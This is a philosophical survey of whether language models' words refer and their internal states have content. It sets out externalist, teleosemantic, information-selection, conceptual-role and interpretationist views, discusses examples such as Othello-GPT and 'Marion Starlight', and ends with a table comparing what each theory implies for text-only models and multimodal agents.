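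They say chatbots are useful because readers supply an "ersatz meaning". Readers pretend that a competent speaker wrote the words and choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something. Baggio and Murphy point out a problem with views like this in *On the referential capacity of language models*. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we want to say that this is false, not just that it is false as some reader interprets it.

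### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen imagine that Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, a false claim that he proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats this in a text message, he says something false about Peano, whereas ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not have said anything. Luke's one substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead, so it can't explain how he refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain it by the history of the word, since Luke got "Peano" from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

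A model trained on the same sentence gets the word from the same community. People have used the marks in its training text to refer to things, so the text is more than a pattern of marks, even if the model has no access to that history. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that models' words refer. They conclude that this depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community, not on whether it has seen or touched anything.

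This makes reference independent of a model's internal workings. Suppose the ants accidentally produced an exact copy of a model's training text, and someone trained a second model on the copy in the same way. The two models would be internal duplicates, but only the first would have learned from words with the right history. An externalist should expect this result, since Putnam said the same about Oscar and his twin.

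Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that Kripke's chains depend on each speaker intending to use a name as others did, an intention the owner of the aardvark Napoleon lacked. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection and answer that any such intention must be undemanding, since children can refer to things without clear ideas about their speech community. They leave open whether models can have such an intention. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) suggests testing whether models can defer to human speakers in the way Putnam and Kripke require.

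Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has been in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write sensible messages, most people would presumably agree that he could refer to Peano. But Izzy is human, and we naturally assume that he means something by his messages. The example therefore suggests that a person can refer to things without perceiving anything outside the chamber, but it leaves open whether reference requires intentions.

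Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history generally grounds its reference. For example, the history of "water" may explain why the word refers to H2O rather than XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything at all.

Cappelen and Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that existing externalist theories include conditions that suit only humans. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a woman called Lucie a credit score of 550. Nothing in its arithmetic is specifically about credit, and the same program could have predicted people's favourite films if it had been trained differently. A natural explanation of why the number is about creditworthiness is that the program learned from scores given by human assessors.

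According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Cappelen and Dever propose that a system can denote the "dominant causal source" of a set of information it received in training, even if the system has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of what a model has learned about the name, the proposal implies that the model refers to the boxer even when it is telling another Muhammad his credit score. Cappelen and Dever could perhaps look instead for the source of the information the model is using at the time. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also point out that most effects don't represent their causes. For example, a dent left in a car by a lamp post is not about the lamp post.

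If models belong to the speech community, their words may affect what ours mean. *Technohybridism* (2026) observes that the debate has mostly ignored this possibility. If people came to defer to models as they now defer to botanists, what "elm" applies to could depend partly on how models use the word.

### What a system was trained to do

Teleosemantics distinguishes representations from other effects by their function. The philosopher Patrick Butlin combines this idea with deference and concludes that chatbots could share our concepts but that systems that only predict text could not. In his view, what a system represents depends on what it must track to do its job. A medical chatbot succeeds only if its diagnosis is right, so some of its internal states would have the function of recording whether the user has a rash. A text predictor only has to produce a likely continuation, so it needs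 to represent only facts about text. Although the chatbot has never seen or felt a rash, it could acquire the concept RASH through language by deference, as people acquire many concepts from experts.

Suppose most of a system's training text describes snakes as slimy. A text predictor does well if it also describes them as slimy, whatever snakes are like. A system that developers reward for true answers does better if it says they are dry.

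Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to function in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it for carrying that information. A model can get this information indirectly, through text that people wrote about the world. For selection, they rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to make a chatbot more helpful and accurate. States that help the chatbot give true answers persist because of the information they carry. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a system can have such states without having a mind or understanding language.

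Unlike Butlin, they think that predicting text may sometimes be enough, particularly in narrow domains such as board games. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, discusses Othello-GPT, a well-known model trained on lists of moves in the game Othello. Li and colleagues, who trained it, found that its internal states recorded the board position. When they altered these states, the model's predictions changed accordingly, even for positions that could not arise in normal play. Tracking the board helps the model predict moves, so training would tend to preserve states that track it.

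However, the list of moves in Othello determines the position, so a state that records the position also records a fact about the text. What people write about whales does not determine what whales are like, so the Othello result is weak evidence that a text predictor's states could be about whales. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the problem is how a representation connects with the thing itself rather than with other representations, but argues that nobody has solved it.

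Butlin's principle still applies to current systems, but it no longer separates chatbots from language models, because a typical chatbot begins as a text predictor and is then fine-tuned on further tasks. Whether its states come to be about the world depends on what the fine-tuning rewards. If people reward answers that merely look true, training may preserve states that track what those people believe. The case that its states are about the world is stronger when developers can check the result of the task, as when the chatbot is trained to write software that has to work.

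Images and tools by themselves matter less than one might expect. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model that receives images may still represent only patterns of pixels, and that attaching a finished language model to a robot does not change what its states are about. But some recent systems, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, learn from images, language, movements and the positions of their own bodies together. Training selects at least some of their states because those states help the system act successfully on things around it. Such states are good candidates for being about those things, both by Butlin's standard and by Coelho Mollo and Millière's.

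When an agent combines a language model with external memory and other tools, it is harder to say what the content belongs to. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that different parts may acquire content in different ways. They also think such content may not match human concepts, since a system might track whatever helps it earn rewards, without dividing the world as we do.

### Meaning without reference

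Piantadosi and Hill answer the octopus argument by denying that meaning depends mainly on reference. People understand "justice" although it has no obvious referent. They also understand "postage stamp", although stamps could be made of glass, exist only online or, for intelligent ants, consist of scents. Something counts as a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. If so, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but lacks other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Reference is one part of a concept's role, and it matters for some concepts but not others.

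The stamp example shows that nobody needs to have considered everything a word is true of. Most externalists would agree, since they think "water" applied to liquids on distant planets long before anyone considered them. The example does not show that "postage stamp" has no extension, or that a role in someone's reasoning is enough to determine that extension.

Piantadosi and Hill also explain how a model could learn such roles from text. People's concepts helped produce the text, so a learner can infer the concepts from the text, much as astronomers can infer a theory of gravity from the moon's movements. Whether a model has succeeded depends on how its internal states relate to one another. Its training data and design don't settle this, so Piantadosi and Hill would reject much of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against models.

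Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply using the concept AND, the easiest case for theories of this kind. An electrical circuit can follow the same pattern as "and" if its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The circuit does not mean "and", because it isn't combining claims that could be true or false. They conclude that a model that follows the pattern doesn't mean "and" either. That conclusion assumes that the model's other words don't express claims, which is the point in dispute. But the circuit shows that following the pattern is not enough to mean "and". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a different doubt, that models may not process language in anything like the way conceptual role semantics describes.

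Baggio and Murphy, who are also internalists, are more sceptical about models. They argue that Mandelkern and Linzen's account suits names and words like "water" but not "democracy", which does not trace back to an object, or "here", since it is unclear where a language model is. They also doubt that the account holds for people. Like Chomsky and Pietroski, they think that words provide instructions to the mind, and that people, rather than words, refer to things. In their view, internalism does not help models, because models lack the mental systems that would carry out those instructions.

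They still want to call a model's statements true or false. They suggest that a summary written by a model can be about electrons because it has the same subject matter as it would if a person had written it, even though neither the model nor its words refer to electrons. An externalist may wonder how much this differs from saying that the words refer.

### Marion Starlight

A model can also use a name that has no earlier history. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a name for that person and state true facts about them. GPT-4 described "Marion Starlight", who took part in the French Revolution, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although probably nobody had used it for him before.

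Up to that point, Lederman and Mahowald defend the view that a model is a tool for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if someone made the copy by accident. They call this derivative reference, because it depends on what the original author wrote. New sentences can have it too. Suppose a program replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Barack Obama". The result is false but meaningful, because the program takes words that already refer and preserves the structure of the sentence. If modern models produce intelligible text because their training text was intelligible, they can do something similar.

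Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that models respond only to statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. If people had written the same sentences but meant something very different by them, a model would have learned the same things and produced the same text. An externalist can reply that a photocopier would also have produced the same copies, but the copies would have meant something different because the originals did.

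That reply doesn't explain "Marion Starlight", because there is no original to copy. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups of people whose intentions might have given the name its reference:

- **Human raters**, who help fine-tune the model. But models without this training can probably perform the task well enough too.
- **The model's creators.** But someone could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and its words would presumably mean the same.
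- **The user.** But a random process might happen to produce the same prompt.
- **Readers.** Lederman and Mahowald find this the most promising option, but readers can also interpret words that the wind has blown into the sand.

A simpler explanation is that the model intends "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives this view some credence should treat a model's use of new names as some evidence that models have intentions.

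Someone who thinks of models as libraries could say that the surrounding description, whose words refer derivatively, fixes the reference, as Le Verrier's description may have done for Neptune. But Le Verrier intended to name whatever fitted his description, and something still has to do for the model what that intention did. The problem is harder in Lederman and Mahowald's second example, in which a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters, invents names for its parts and describes the picture using those names. The parts did not exist before the model drew them, so nobody could have written about them.

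### Having a concept and finding one

Even if a model's words refer and its internal states have content, the model may not have concepts in the full sense. If a system has reusable concepts and can represent that skin is red and that a plant is green, it should also be able to represent that skin is green. Butlin requires this kind of recombination and thinks chatbots could be capable of it. Shea, in the *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, considers whether a model that has learned how colours resemble one another could use that knowledge to simulate seeing them. If so, even current models may be capable of sensory representation.

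Wu warns against inferring too much from a representation, even one that has content and guides a system's reasoning. Two systems could have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, and so give identical answers to every question about the map, including questions about routes nobody has considered. If both then receive complete reports of how six places in a different area are connected, one might make a new map while the other keeps using the old one. Questions about the original map could not have revealed this difference.

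Similarly, the experiments on Othello-GPT show that it uses a representation of the board, but not that the trained model could work out an unfamiliar game by watching people play. If someone gave a model the complete rules of a new game, its success would show only that it can acquire a concept from a description. Wu does not require these further abilities for having a concept. People understand many concepts they could not have discovered themselves. A model might likewise apply the zoologists' concept of a fish correctly without being able to find a better way to group animals.

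*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence. These patterns may draw attention to something essential to concepts that most earlier researchers overlooked. One example could be consistency across tasks, which the language model tested in 2023 lacked.

### What each theory implies

The table compares a model trained only to predict text with an agent that processes both text and images and learns from the results of its actions. Some of the verdicts on the agent apply a theory to a case its defenders have not discussed.

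| What fixes content | Text-only model | Multimodal agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The producer's intentions** (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Its words are meaningless | Its words are meaningless unless it has suitable beliefs and intentions |
| **A word's history in a community** (Mandelkern and Linzen) | Its words refer if it belongs to the community | The same, since perception is not required |
| **The main causal source of information** (Cappelen and Dever) | Its words can refer to things that people wrote about | Its words can also refer to things it detects itself |
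| **Function** (Butlin) | Its states represent only text | Its states can represent whatever it has to track to do its tasks |
| **Information and selection** (Coelho Mollo and Millière) | Its states may refer, most plausibly in narrow domains | Its states refer if training selected them for information about the world |
| **Role among internal states** (Piantadosi and Hill) | It probably has part of what people mean | It can have more, including how things look |
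| **Instructions to the mind** (Baggio and Murphy) | Neither it nor its words refer, but its text can be about things | The same, unless it has the mental systems that people use |
| **The best explanation of behaviour** (Lederman and Mahowald) | Its words can refer derivatively, and new names are some evidence of intentions | The same, with more behaviour to explain |
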